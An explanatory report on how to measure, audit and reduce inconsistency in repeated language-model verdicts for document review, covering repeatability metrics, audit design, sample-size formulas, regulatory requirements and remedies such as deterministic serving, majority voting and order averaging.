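For agents that search files themselves, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures the consistency of outcomes separately from the consistency of the agent's actions and their order. Two runs might both approve a file after opening different documents.

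### Measuring free text

Some reviews end in a written opinion instead of a label. Shyr and colleagues developed four scores for this kind of output, two for repeatability under the same prompt and two for reproducibility across five prompts. They tested three models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases. They ran each model 100 times with each prompt on every question and case, which produced 912,000 responses.

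The semantic scores compare meanings. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity between two embeddings, called the cosine, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The repeatability score is

semantic repeatability = (1 + average cosine between pairs of runs) / 2

Two responses with unrelated embeddings would therefore score 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.

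The internal scores use the probabilities from which the model picks each token. They are based on entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. Internal repeatability is 1 minus the ratio of average entropy to maximum possible entropy. It measures uncertainty in token choice, including between harmless variations in wording, but doesn't measure whether the runs reached different conclusions.

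Shyr and colleagues measure semantic reproducibility by averaging the embeddings of the 100 runs for each prompt and comparing the averages. This separates the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs, but an unreliable model can still score high. Suppose a model diagnosed meningitis in half the runs and migraine in the other half, whichever prompt it received. The averages would be nearly identical, so reproducibility would be nearly perfect. Any two runs would still disagree half the time, which only the repeatability score would show.

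Internal reproducibility compares how uncertain the model was under each prompt, so two prompts that led to different diagnoses with equal confidence would get a perfect score.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility, ahead of ChatGPT-4. Shyr and colleagues had accuracy data only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. In those data, consistency was generally not linked to accuracy, except that higher internal repeatability was associated with correct diagnoses when the prompt asked for intuitive reasoning.

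### The numbers to report together

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more measures, which should point in the same direction. For repeated model verdicts, a useful minimum is:

- the number of items and runs, what changed between runs, and how often each verdict occurred
- the flip rate and the pairwise disagreement, with missing answers counted separately
- the share of items with the same verdict in every run but different cited evidence
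- accuracy, consistent correctness and the share of persistent errors, if the right answers are known

Some kinds of verdict need a further number.

| Kind of verdict | Add |
|---|---|
| Unordered labels, such as Satisfied or Cannot determine | Fleiss' kappa, next to the raw agreement |
| Ordered labels, such as low to high risk | Weighted kappa, and the share of items that cross the line that matters |
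| Scores | The ICC for a single run, and the flip rate at the pass mark |
| Selected documents | Overlap, and the number each run selected |
| Free text | Semantic repeatability, and the flip rate of the conclusion |

If the researchers also publish every verdict, with one row per item and one column per run, readers can calculate most of the other measures themselves.

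## How should an audit measure the variation?

An audit should first repeat unchanged requests on a sample of real files, then test whether the verdicts change when the order, length, day or route does. The number of different documents usually matters more than the number of runs per document, because a hundred runs of one contract don't show how much the verdicts on another would vary.

### Record the whole configuration

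Before the first run, the auditor should record everything besides the documents and questions that could change the answer. For a system that a company runs itself, Suzuki lists the software that extracts and searches the text, the prompt and permitted labels, the model's weights, the version and settings of the serving software, and the type of GPU. A customer of a commercial model can't see all of this, but can still record the exact request, the route, the time, the model version named in each response, and any settings the provider rejected.

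Without this record, an auditor who finds a difference can't trace its cause, and nobody can later confirm that the system in use is the one that passed the audit.

The model may receive different text each time it reviews the same document. When Suzuki ran the program that extracts text from scanned pages on sixteen documents at once, without batch invariance, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents. An auditor who had kept only the original PDFs would probably have attributed any resulting change in the verdict to the model that gives it.

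Suzuki guards against this by saving a hash after every stage. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that almost certainly changes if even one character does. After a switch to another type of GPU, the hashes showed that the extracted text had changed for 10 of 43 scanned documents and that the model had received a different prompt for 126 of 776 items.

### Choose real items and mark the borderline ones

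The items should be a random sample of the files the system will judge in practice. If the auditor picks clean, typical examples instead, few verdicts will change and the measured rate will be too low.

A random sample may contain few borderline files, which are the most likely to get different verdicts on different runs. The auditor can add more, such as files on which earlier human reviewers disagreed, but must then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall rate. Suppose one file in ten is borderline, and the audit tests 100 borderline files and 100 clear ones. If two runs disagree on 20 percent of the borderline files and 1 percent of the clear ones, the simple average is 10.5 percent, but the weighted rate is only 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 percent. The audit should also report each group's rate, because the overall rate understates how often the runs disagree on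 borderline files.

The auditor can use separate pilot runs to pick borderline items, but shouldn't pick them by which verdicts flipped in the audit's own runs. Some items flip in those runs by luck, so a group chosen that way would look less stable than it is.

### Repeat first, then change one condition at a time

Without repeat runs on the unchanged input as a baseline, an auditor would attribute every changed verdict to the rearrangement. In the contract study by Zhang and colleagues, that would probably have been wrong for more than half of the changed verdicts.

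Adding pages to a file can also push the deciding passage deeper. The following design separates the effects of order, depth and length. It applies to items where an expert has identified the document that settles the question.

| Condition | Deciding document | Other documents | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | First | Original order | None |
| Order | First | Reversed | None |
| Depth | Last | Original order | None |
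| Length | First | Original order | 200 pages after the file |
| Length and depth | Last | Original order | 200 pages before the file |

Comparing the baseline with the length condition isolates the effect of the added text, because the deciding document comes first in both. Comparing the baseline with the depth condition shows the effect of depth in a short file, and comparing the last two rows shows it in a long one. The added pages must not change the right answer, and the auditor should state whether they are irrelevant or merely similar, since models find similar passages harder to ignore. Items whose verdict depends on something being absent have no deciding document, so they can be used only in the order and length comparisons.

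In a balanced design, every item goes through every condition the same number of times. If the long version used harder contracts than the baseline, the result would partly measure the difference between contracts. The auditor should also shuffle the requests so that all conditions run during the same hours. Otherwise an overnight change in the provider's system could look like an effect of order.

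Running each of the five conditions three times takes 15 requests per item, or 1,500 for 100 items. Suzuki's commercial calls cost about 13 cents each on average, so the audit would cost around $200 at that rate. Long files and expensive models could cost several times as much.

### Come back on another day

The auditor should repeat the baseline on at least two days and through every route the organization uses. A one-day test would have missed the changes in Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts, and a test of one route would have missed the differences in Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations.

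A system that passes an audit can still change afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a medical software consultancy, describes a proposal the consultancy made to the FDA in 2024. The proposal was to rerun a fixed performance test every night to detect when a cloud provider changes its model without notice.

Such a test only works if the auditor knows how much verdicts normally vary between runs. If two runs of a model normally disagree on 8 percent of items, a nightly run of 70 items will differ from the reference run on five or six of them even when nothing has changed. Ten differences would still be unremarkable, but twenty would be a good reason to investigate. Without this baseline, the organization would either raise an alarm after every run or start ignoring the results.

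### Count documents, not runs

If a model judges 100 contracts five times each, it produces 500 verdicts, but the five verdicts on each contract are not independent. When a contract is clear, the second verdict will nearly always repeat the first and add little information. An analysis that treats all 500 verdicts as independent will make the result look more precise than it is.

The effect of treating repeated runs as independent is known for one task, solving programming problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the website LeetCode, whose own judge graded each solution as pass or fail. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs in all. Pooling the runs as if they were independent typically made the confidence interval for performance on new problems half as wide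 as it should have been.

The same pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been when used instead to estimate how well the model would do if it attempted these 99 problems again. Pooling mixes the uncertainty from the choice of problems with the uncertainty from variation between runs, so the interval is wrong for both. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

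The number of independent verdicts that repeated runs are worth is roughly

items × runs / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation between runs of the same item. It was 0.74 for the median model in this study. At that value, five runs on each of 100 items are worth about 126 independent verdicts instead of 500.

An auditor can avoid the mistake by resampling whole documents. A program draws 100 contracts at random from the 100 in the audit, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each contract it draws. It then calculates the disagreement rate. It repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the rates. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions. If the auditor asks several questions about each contract, the answers should also stay together, because an unusual contract can affect all of them.

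### Count the answers that never came

Some requests fail before the model answers, for example because of a network or account problem. Suzuki lost 78 calls when a credit balance ran out and 12 to a rate limit, and resent them. Resending is reasonable because these failures are unrelated to the item, but the audit should log every retry.

An audit should include cases where a model runs out of space or returns something unreadable, because these failures are part of its behavior. Dropping them makes a model look better, especially if it fails on the hard items. In the first contract study, Qwen-3.5-4B was right in all twelve runs on 17 of 30 items, so its consistent correctness was 57 percent. Three other items had at least one invalid run, and excluding them would have raised the figure to 63 percent.

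Zhang and colleagues counted an invalid answer as wrong. An audit of consistency is clearest if it reports two rates, one that counts a missing verdict as a change and one that includes only pairs in which both verdicts are valid. If the system in daily use automatically retries unreadable answers, the audit should do the same and report how often it retried.

### How many items and how many runs?

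A simple formula shows how little a short series of identical verdicts proves. If each run has a probability q of departing from the usual verdict, the chance that n runs all give the usual one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still compatible with n unchanged runs, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five runs on one item all give the same verdict, the upper limit on the probability that a run gives a different verdict is 45 percent. The same formula can be applied to the share of items that would flip within a set of runs like the one in the audit. If none of 70 items flips, the upper limit on that share is 4.2 percent, provided that the items are independent and represent the files in question.

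| Unchanged runs of one item, or items without a flip | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of Suzuki's 70 requests, or 16 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 9 to 26 percent. With four times as many requests and the same rate, the interval would be about 12 to 20 percent.

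With a fixed budget, the auditor must choose between more items and more runs per item. Suppose that one item in ten is equally likely to get either of two verdicts and the rest always get the same verdict, so the true pairwise disagreement rate is 5 percent. The table shows the standard error, the typical distance between the audit's estimate and the true rate, for four ways to spend 600 requests.

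| Items | Runs per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.2 points |
| 120 | 5 | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 10 | 2.0 points |

Two or three runs on many items work best in this example. The numbers are invented, but the reason applies generally. An audit of 60 items may happen to include three toss-ups or nine, and running the same items more times can't correct that.

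Identifying which items are unstable takes more runs. If an item's two possible verdicts are equally likely, three runs will all agree 25 percent of the time. If one verdict comes up in only one run out of ten, three runs will all agree 73 percent of the time. An auditor who needs a list of unstable items could run everything three times and then repeat the borderline items ten or twenty times. The overall rate should still come from the first stage, because the second over-represents unstable items.

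### Separate the sources of variation

Repeating a request more times reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of an order that stays the same in every run. Generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, separates these effects by dividing the total variance into components.

Suppose an audit codes each verdict as 1 for Satisfied and 0 for anything else, and finds these components:

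- The item variance is 0.15. It measures how much items differ in the share of runs that return Satisfied, averaged over all orders.
- The item-by-order variance is 0.02. It measures how much the order changes that share for particular items, raising it for some and lowering it for others.
- The residual variance is 0.04. It measures how much runs of the same item in the same order differ.

Reliability is the share of the variance in an item's average verdict that comes from real differences between items:

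reliability = V(item) / (V(item) + V(item-by-order)/number of orders + V(residual)/total runs)

| Runs of each item | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02 + 0.04) | 0.71 |
| Five runs in one order | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02 + 0.008) | 0.84 |
| Unlimited runs in one order | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02) | 0.88 |
| One run in each of five orders | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.004 + 0.008) | 0.93 |

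Using a different order for each of five runs costs no more than repeating the same order, and it gives a reliability of 0.93, which no number of runs in a single order could reach.

For verdicts with two values, an auditor can calculate the variance components from how often pairs of runs disagree. The residual variance is half the disagreement rate between runs in the same order, so a variance of 0.04 means those runs disagree 8 percent of the time. The item-by-order variance is half the additional disagreement between runs in different orders. Those runs disagree 12 percent of the time, which is 4 points more, so the item-by-order variance is 0.02. An auditor who only repeated the original order would have missed this component, which is a third of the variation between runs.

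The calculation's most important assumption is that no order makes Satisfied more common across all items. If such shifts between orders had a variance of 0.01, the reliabilities for one run, five runs in one order and five different orders would fall to 0.68, 0.80 and 0.91. A shift that is the same for every item would not affect the ranking of items reviewed in the same order, but it does matter when the verdict itself counts.

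The orders in the audit must also resemble those that will occur in practice, and each run must be independent of the others, given its item and order. A change in the provider's system during the audit would break that independence.

The reliability of 0.93 is for the average of five runs. An organization that runs each file once gets a reliability of 0.71, however many runs the auditor made. Like any ICC, this reliability also depends on how much the items differ.

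### What more runs can and can't buy

If the audit estimates an average, such as accuracy or the share of contracts that a model marks Satisfied, repetition soon stops helping. Zhou and colleagues describe the limit with a ratio. Unlimited runs can reduce the variance of an average score by at most a factor of

1 + variance between runs of an item / variance between items

The median variance ratio across 14 of the models tested was 1.34. Because the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the model that gained most. The gains are limited because, on about 80 percent of the problems, a model either passed in all five runs or failed in all five.

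With the invented components above, the factor is 1 + 0.06/0.15 = 1.4, close to their median. If an auditor has 500 requests, the standard error for the share marked Satisfied is 4.0 percentage points when they review 100 contracts in five orders each, and 2.0 points when they review 500 different contracts once each.

These limits come from programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. A task with more borderline items, or a model with more random sampling, would benefit more from repetition. Running each item several times may also make sense when new items are expensive, for example when an expert has to spend an hour deciding the right verdict on each contract. In the programming study, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

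Two or three runs are still necessary because a single run cannot show variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues give this as their main reason for repeating runs.

Five or ten runs do not always seem to be enough. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) proposes a procedure for asking language models the same question repeatedly, based on about 190,000 observations from five earlier studies of which brands models recommend. The first version set fixed tiers for the number of runs, such as 15 for a reliability of 0.81. Żatuchin withdrew these tiers in the second version because they were based on synthetic data that had replaced the real study files.

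The corrected results show why a fixed number of runs can't work. On 250 different questions, the number of brands in the answers had a reliability of 0.96 after five runs, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.80. On five versions of a single question about gifts, the reliability after five runs was only 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. Reliability was lower there because the five versions were nearly the same question and so were harder to tell apart than the 250 questions, whose typical answers were very different.

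Żatuchin now recommends a small pilot and the rule

runs = 4 × residual variance / variance between items

The rule uses 4 because a reliability of 0.80 means that the variance between items is four times the remaining variance in the average. With the components above and a new order for each run, the rule gives 4 × 0.06/0.15 = 1.6, which rounds up to two runs. For the gift question it would give about 54 runs, but the interval extends from about 19 runs to the possibility that no number would be enough, so the pilot is too small to determine how many runs the full study needs.

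The rule's predictions agreed with three outside datasets in 37 of 39 cases, which is encouraging. But all the evidence concerns brand recommendations, and the author's company sells a product that uses the procedure. The rule also gives the number of runs that are enough to tell items apart, whereas a consistency audit measures how many verdicts would change if someone asked again.

### Compare a text with itself

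An auditor can test a model that chooses the better of two texts by giving it two identical ones. The right verdict is a tie, so the auditor doesn't need an expert to determine it. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) named their test after the signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

One test used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public set of prompts with better and worse answers. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a worse answer. Each model made both comparisons under neutral instructions and under strict ones. Passing required 95 percent confidence that a model preferred one copy over the other less than 5 percent of the time, and that it picked the better answer over the worse one at least 75 percent of the time.

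Neither model ever chose one copy over the other, which puts the upper limit on the rate of such choices at 2.9 percent. Under the neutral instructions, the models picked the better answer 82 and 87 percent of the time, and both passed. Under the strict instructions, they picked it 59 and 79 percent of the time, and both failed, the second because its lower limit was 74.5 percent.

An audit needs some items with known answers, even if its main subject is variation, because a useless model can still be consistent. A model that always declared a tie would do perfectly on identical texts, and one that answered "Cannot determine" to every question about a medical device would pass every test of consistency.

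Usami and colleagues also show how an overall rate can mislead. In an early test, Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but chose a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank ones. The combined false preference rate is 67 percent, which describes neither group. A review system may receive a blank text if a scan fails, so an audit should include some blank files and report their results separately.

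The opposite happened in a later test of 485 tasks. One model passed both requirements overall, but under the strict instructions it picked the better answer on only 58 of 154 tasks about following precise instructions. A company using the model for such tasks would have learned little from the overall pass.

### Set the threshold from the cost of a mistake

Before it sees the audit results, the organization should decide how much variation it will accept. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a threshold that the system has already met.

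The cost of a wrong verdict is a good starting point for an audit. Suppose an expert's check costs $50 and catches any mistake, while a missed requirement costs $5,000 to fix later. The organization should then use the model's verdicts without a check only if fewer than 1 percent of them are wrong, because above that rate the checks cost less than the mistakes.

Disagreement between runs can show that a model fails this requirement. If every item has exactly one right label, at least one of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. Therefore

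share of wrong verdicts ≥ pairwise disagreement / 2

If an organization allows at most 1 percent of verdicts to be wrong, two runs of the same review can disagree on at most 2 percent of verdicts, because at least one verdict in each disagreeing pair is wrong. If the runs disagree on 8 percent, at least 4 percent of single verdicts are wrong, and the organization can reject the system for unchecked use without an answer key. A model that meets the disagreement limit still needs an accuracy test, because an error repeated in every run causes no disagreement.

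The upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate should meet the threshold, not just the estimate. To show that disagreement is below 2 percent, an auditor who runs each item twice needs 149 items with no disagreements, or 236 with at most one. Suzuki's 70 requests were too few to show this, even for the deployments that never changed a verdict.

An audit should also set different limits for different kinds of change. If 1 percent of items switch between Satisfied and Not satisfied, and each switch costs $5,000, the expected cost is $50 per item reviewed. If another 8 percent switch to "Cannot determine" and each needs a $50 check, that adds only $4. In literature screening, wrongly dropping a paper does much more harm than wrongly keeping one, so the limit should be stricter for papers that some runs drop. Usami and colleagues used limits of 5 and 75 percent as working rules and don't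 present them as suitable for every application.

### What the rules ask for

Regulators ask for consistent performance, but according to Suzuki, no regulation or regulatory guidance requires byte-for-byte identical output. That conclusion is more credible because Suzuki's employer sells a system that produces identical output and would benefit from such a requirement.

In the United States, Part 11 of the FDA's regulations covers electronic records and signatures. Suzuki quotes its requirement to validate systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance". Part 11 applies to records that other rules require, here the expert's recorded judgment. The FDA has used discretion in enforcing it since 2003.

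In its questions for a November 2024 advisory committee meeting, the FDA noted that generative systems can be intended to give "variable outputs for the same inputs" (FDA, 2024). The committee recommended that FDA reviewers see a measurement of repeatability and reproducibility before a device goes on sale, but recognized that this may be hard when the device uses another company's model.

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on these devices. According to Innolitics' summary, the paper proposes ten areas of testing, one of which covers repeated runs, rewording, input order and long conversations, much like the audit described here. The tests would apply to the finished device as people use it, not just the underlying model, and developers would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The paper warns that tests for software with fixed outputs "may not be appropriate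 for GenAI-enabled devices", as quoted by Digital Health Insights.

The discussion paper would also tie the evidence required to the level of risk. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, that risk depends on how directly the software guides or takes action and on the consequences of a wrong output. The discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would need, so it gives no maximum flip rate.

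FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for applications. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) issued draft review points for generative AI devices in September 2026, and Suzuki reports that these also include reproducibility across repeated runs.

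The strictest text is the draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It would cover only "models with a deterministic output" (quoted in Suzuki) and would exclude language models from critical uses. The drafting group has since discussed admitting generative models where the risk is low enough, and the text was still a draft in October 2026.

The EU's AI Act, which applies more widely, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On a literal reading, a system with steady accuracy might meet that requirement even if it was wrong about different files each month. Suzuki gives 2028 as the Act's starting date for medical devices that need an outside assessment.

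## What reduces the variation, and what does each remedy leave?

An organization that runs its own model can get exactly the same verdict every time it repeats an unchanged request, but running a model repeatedly does not correct an error that it makes every time. The remedies also reduce different kinds of variation, so the choice depends on which test the verdicts fail.

| Remedy | Repeating the request | Changing the order | Lengthening the file |
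|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic serving | Removes the variation | No effect | No effect |
| Majority vote over identical requests | Usually reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Averaging or voting over several orders | Usually reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Training for order-consistent scores | Not aimed at it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Splitting the file or the question | Can raise or lower it | Removes it between items judged separately | Shortens each request, but may leave out evidence |
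| Sending disagreements to a person | Catches some errors | Catches some, if the runs use different orders | Catches some, if the runs use different lengths |

### Identical output at every stage

Suzuki built a review pipeline in which every stage, from reading the PDFs to writing the verdict, returns the same output for the same input. The pipeline extracts the text and cuts it into passages of up to 1,400 characters. For each pairing of a device and a requirement, it finds the six passages that match best and sends them to the open model Gemma 4 31B, which returns a verdict, a reason and quotations. A program then deletes any quotation that isn't in the source. If no quotations remain, it changes the verdict to "Cannot determine".

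Suzuki ran the pipeline on 337 public FDA documents about glucose meters, producing 776 verdicts, then repeated the process under conditions that should make no difference. These included starting from an empty database, reversing the order of the documents, processing up to 16 items at once, stopping the software partway through, adding and deleting a document, and moving to another machine with the same type of GPU. The output for every document and every verdict matched at every stage. Four runs on 85 documents about infusion pumps, with 516 verdicts, also matched each other.

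The steps before the final model have to be deterministic too. The model that reads scanned pages also needs batch invariance, and the search step has to compare the question with every passage, because faster approximate searches can return different ones.

Two changes to the set-up stopped the results from matching. On another type of GPU, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. The model had received exactly the same prompt for 30 of these, so most of the changes came from its arithmetic and not from the search step. Lowering the limit on how much text the server could process in one step changed only a handful of verdicts when eight items ran at once, but it changed the full output on 114 items in one run and 122 in another.

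Batch invariance adds 18 percent to the running time. This is a modest increase for a small job, since the pipeline produced all 776 verdicts in about 20 minutes on one rented GPU, for $0.76.

Only organizations that can run the model themselves can use the method, and it doesn't work with every model. Suzuki could not run the newer Qwen3.8-27B in batch-invariant mode, and without that mode the model changed its verdict on 12 of 70 requests. Nobody outside Suzuki's company, which sells the pipeline, has reproduced the result yet.

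An organization also can't assume that a "deterministic" setting removes all variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM, the serving program Suzuki used, and of SGLang. It checked whether a model's scores for the next token stayed bit-for-bit identical when the server batched, divided or cached the same text differently. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons in every category. For example, changing the batch altered the scores in 40 to 103 of 296 comparisons, depending on the program and its settings.

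A tiny difference in scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so verdicts would not necessarily have changed as often as these tests failed. Still, the failures show that each combination of model and software needs its own test. Qin and colleagues' own serving program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was still slower than vLLM's ordinary mode. Another new method, *CoRun* (2026), increased output by 15 to 324 percent over batch-invariant serving, so determinism probably slows generation less than it used to.

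### A fixed answer to a borderline question

Deterministic serving makes a borderline verdict repeatable, but the verdict is still borderline. Suppose a model returns "Satisfied" in 60 percent of ordinary runs on an item and "Cannot determine" in the other 40 percent. A deterministic system returns the same one of these verdicts every time, but on a different GPU it might always return the other.

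Suppose a file contains 100 such items and Satisfied is the right verdict for all of them. An ordinary run would get about 40 wrong. If its fixed verdicts resemble those of an ordinary run, a deterministic system would also get about 40 wrong, but the same 40 every time the file was resubmitted. The flip rate would fall to zero and consistent correctness would rise to about 60 percent, but a single verdict would be no more likely to be right. The errors would also be harder to find, because resubmitting the file would no longer reveal them.

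An organization gains control over what changes between runs. If it adds a document and reruns the review, any verdict that differs must be due to the new document, whereas in an ordinary deployment some verdicts would have changed anyway. An auditor can also regenerate an old verdict along with the passages it was based on.

An organization may not be able to reproduce outputs for as long as it must keep its records. Suzuki notes that European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implantable devices, which may be longer than a type of GPU stays available. The organization therefore still has to store the original outputs.

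### Majority voting

A majority vote runs the same item several times and accepts the most common verdict. If each run is independently right with probability p, and there are only two possible verdicts, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each run independently gives the correct verdict with probability p, the majority verdict of three runs is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.7, this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so voting helps. At p = 0.3, it is 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, so voting makes the correct verdict less likely. At p = 0, where the error is persistent, the majority verdict is wrong however many runs are used.

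Voting makes the result more repeatable whether it helps or harms accuracy. At both p = 0.7 and p = 0.3, two single runs disagree 42 percent of the time, while two majority votes of three runs each disagree 34 percent of the time. An auditor who measured only consistency would record the same improvement in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues used their contract answers to check how often voting helps. They had twelve answers per item from each of four models, and they averaged the results over every eligible set of three. A verdict needed two of the three votes, and a three-way tie counted as wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single answer, in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the wrong or missing answers on the 93 additional contracts came from items where the model gave the same wrong verdict all twelve times.

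| Model | Identical requests, 30 items | Different arrangements, 30 items | Different arrangements, 93 more items | Share of errors that were persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.40 | +0.83 | −1.02 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | +1.11 | +0.36 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.09 | +0.19 | −0.65 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.41 | +0.59 | −0.63 | 42% |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the cost always triples. For Sonnet, it rose from 1.1 to 3.3 cents per verdict on the same requests.

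Persistent errors only partly explain why voting helped so little, since more than half of Terra's and Sonnet's errors were on items where the verdict varied. On those items, the wrong verdict was often the more common one. With identical requests, voting changed 2.04 percent of Terra's answers from wrong to right and 1.95 percent from right to wrong. In Adam and colleagues' risk-of-bias ratings, the most common of five ratings was also no better than the first.

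Voting works better when errors are independent, but runs of the same model tend to share mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts whose errors have an average correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for repeated runs, they count as only about 2.6 independent votes. In the study, giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, was meant to make the errors more independent, but it didn't help.

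More elaborate ways of counting votes don't seem to help either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared them with a plain majority in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and none was reliably better. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that majority voting itself hurts small models on most hard science problems.

### Averaging over orders

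When a model gives scores, an organization can submit the same candidates in several orders and average each candidate's scores. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, divide a score into two parts:

score = average over all orders + effect of this order

Averaging over K random orders divides the variance due to order by K, so ten orders cut the standard deviation from this source to about a third. Averaging doesn't remove error that is the same in every order, so a candidate that the model consistently underrates stays underrated.

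Always using the same order, such as alphabetical, takes less computation, but like deterministic serving, it settles on one of the possible results, which hides the order effect.

Frohmann and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters Labs, tested averaging scores across document orders on searches in 18 collections, two of them legal. For each query, a model scored up to 100 documents in groups of 20, and a fixed cutoff decided which ones to keep. They shuffled the documents ten times and measured the overlap between the kept sets. With the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, the overlap between two orders was 0.44. Averaging each score over ten orders raised it to 0.71 but took ten times as much computation.

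Cheaper changes to the request didn't measurably help. Distributing the documents more evenly among the groups improved the ranking but not the overlap, and statistically correcting the scores improved neither.

### Training a model to ignore order

Frohmann and colleagues also trained the model to depend less on order, so that it needs only one pass in use. During training, the model scores the same documents in two orders, and the training process minimizes

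(score − target score)² + λ × variance of the score between orders

where λ sets how much weight consistency gets. The first term is essential. Without it, the model becomes consistent by giving scores that have nothing to do with relevance.

The table compares the results. Ranking quality measures how well the top ten documents are chosen and ordered, and the best possible score is 1.

| System | Orders per query | Overlap of kept documents | Ranking quality |
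|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 1 | 0.44 | 0.370 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained, averaged | 10 | 0.71 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 1 | 0.66 | 0.449 |
| Qwen3-4B, order-consistent training | 1 | 0.84 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.468 |

Order-consistent training produced more overlap than ten-fold averaging, cost a tenth as much to run, and had almost the same ranking quality. GPT-5.4 ranked the documents slightly better, but the set of documents it kept was less stable.

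At an overlap of 0.84, the outcome for a fair number of documents still depends on the order. Much more variation remained when the model compared several responses to the same prompt and picked a preferred and a rejected one. Changing the order changed the chosen pair 88 percent of the time without training, 66 percent with order-consistent training and 64 percent with averaging.

Training also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model usually can't do it. Averaging requires only more requests.

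### Splitting the work

The surest way to stop one candidate's position from affecting another's verdict is to judge each in a separate request. Frohmann and colleagues found that this did not lower ranking quality on document relevance. A model trained to score one document at a time reached 0.466, compared with 0.459 for the order-consistent model that scored 20 together. But on questions that require facts from several documents, the order-consistent model's ranking quality was 0.043 higher when it processed the documents together, because separating them removed necessary context.

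Splitting a long file can also recover some of the accuracy that models lose on long inputs. GPT-5.4 kept far more eligible papers when it screened abstracts in batches of about 100 than when it received all 1,131 at once, although Figalová and colleagues couldn't show that batch size was the cause.

Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026), in *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, split the questions as well as the text. Their system searches web pages for evidence of which hospitals use which software, and it requires a quotation for every claim. To check a claim, GPT-6 Luna answers several narrow yes-or-no questions about at most 6,000 characters around the quotation, plus anything an earlier step has passed on. The system runs this check in five separate calls and keeps the claim only if the model answers yes to every applicable question in most of those calls.

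One reason for the five votes is that single calls varied so much. Three identical requests to list the claims on one page returned 1, 39 and 2 claims. Asking for less at once also made the quotations more accurate. When the model reported a single claim, about 6 percent of its quotations presented separate pieces of text as continuous, compared with 15 percent when it reported four to seven claims.

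Splitting a question into parts can make the final verdict less stable if each part is answered only once. Suppose the verdict is yes only when all seven answers are yes, and each answer, normally yes, independently changes to no in 3 percent of runs. The verdict then changes in 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19 percent, of runs. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 0.2 percent.

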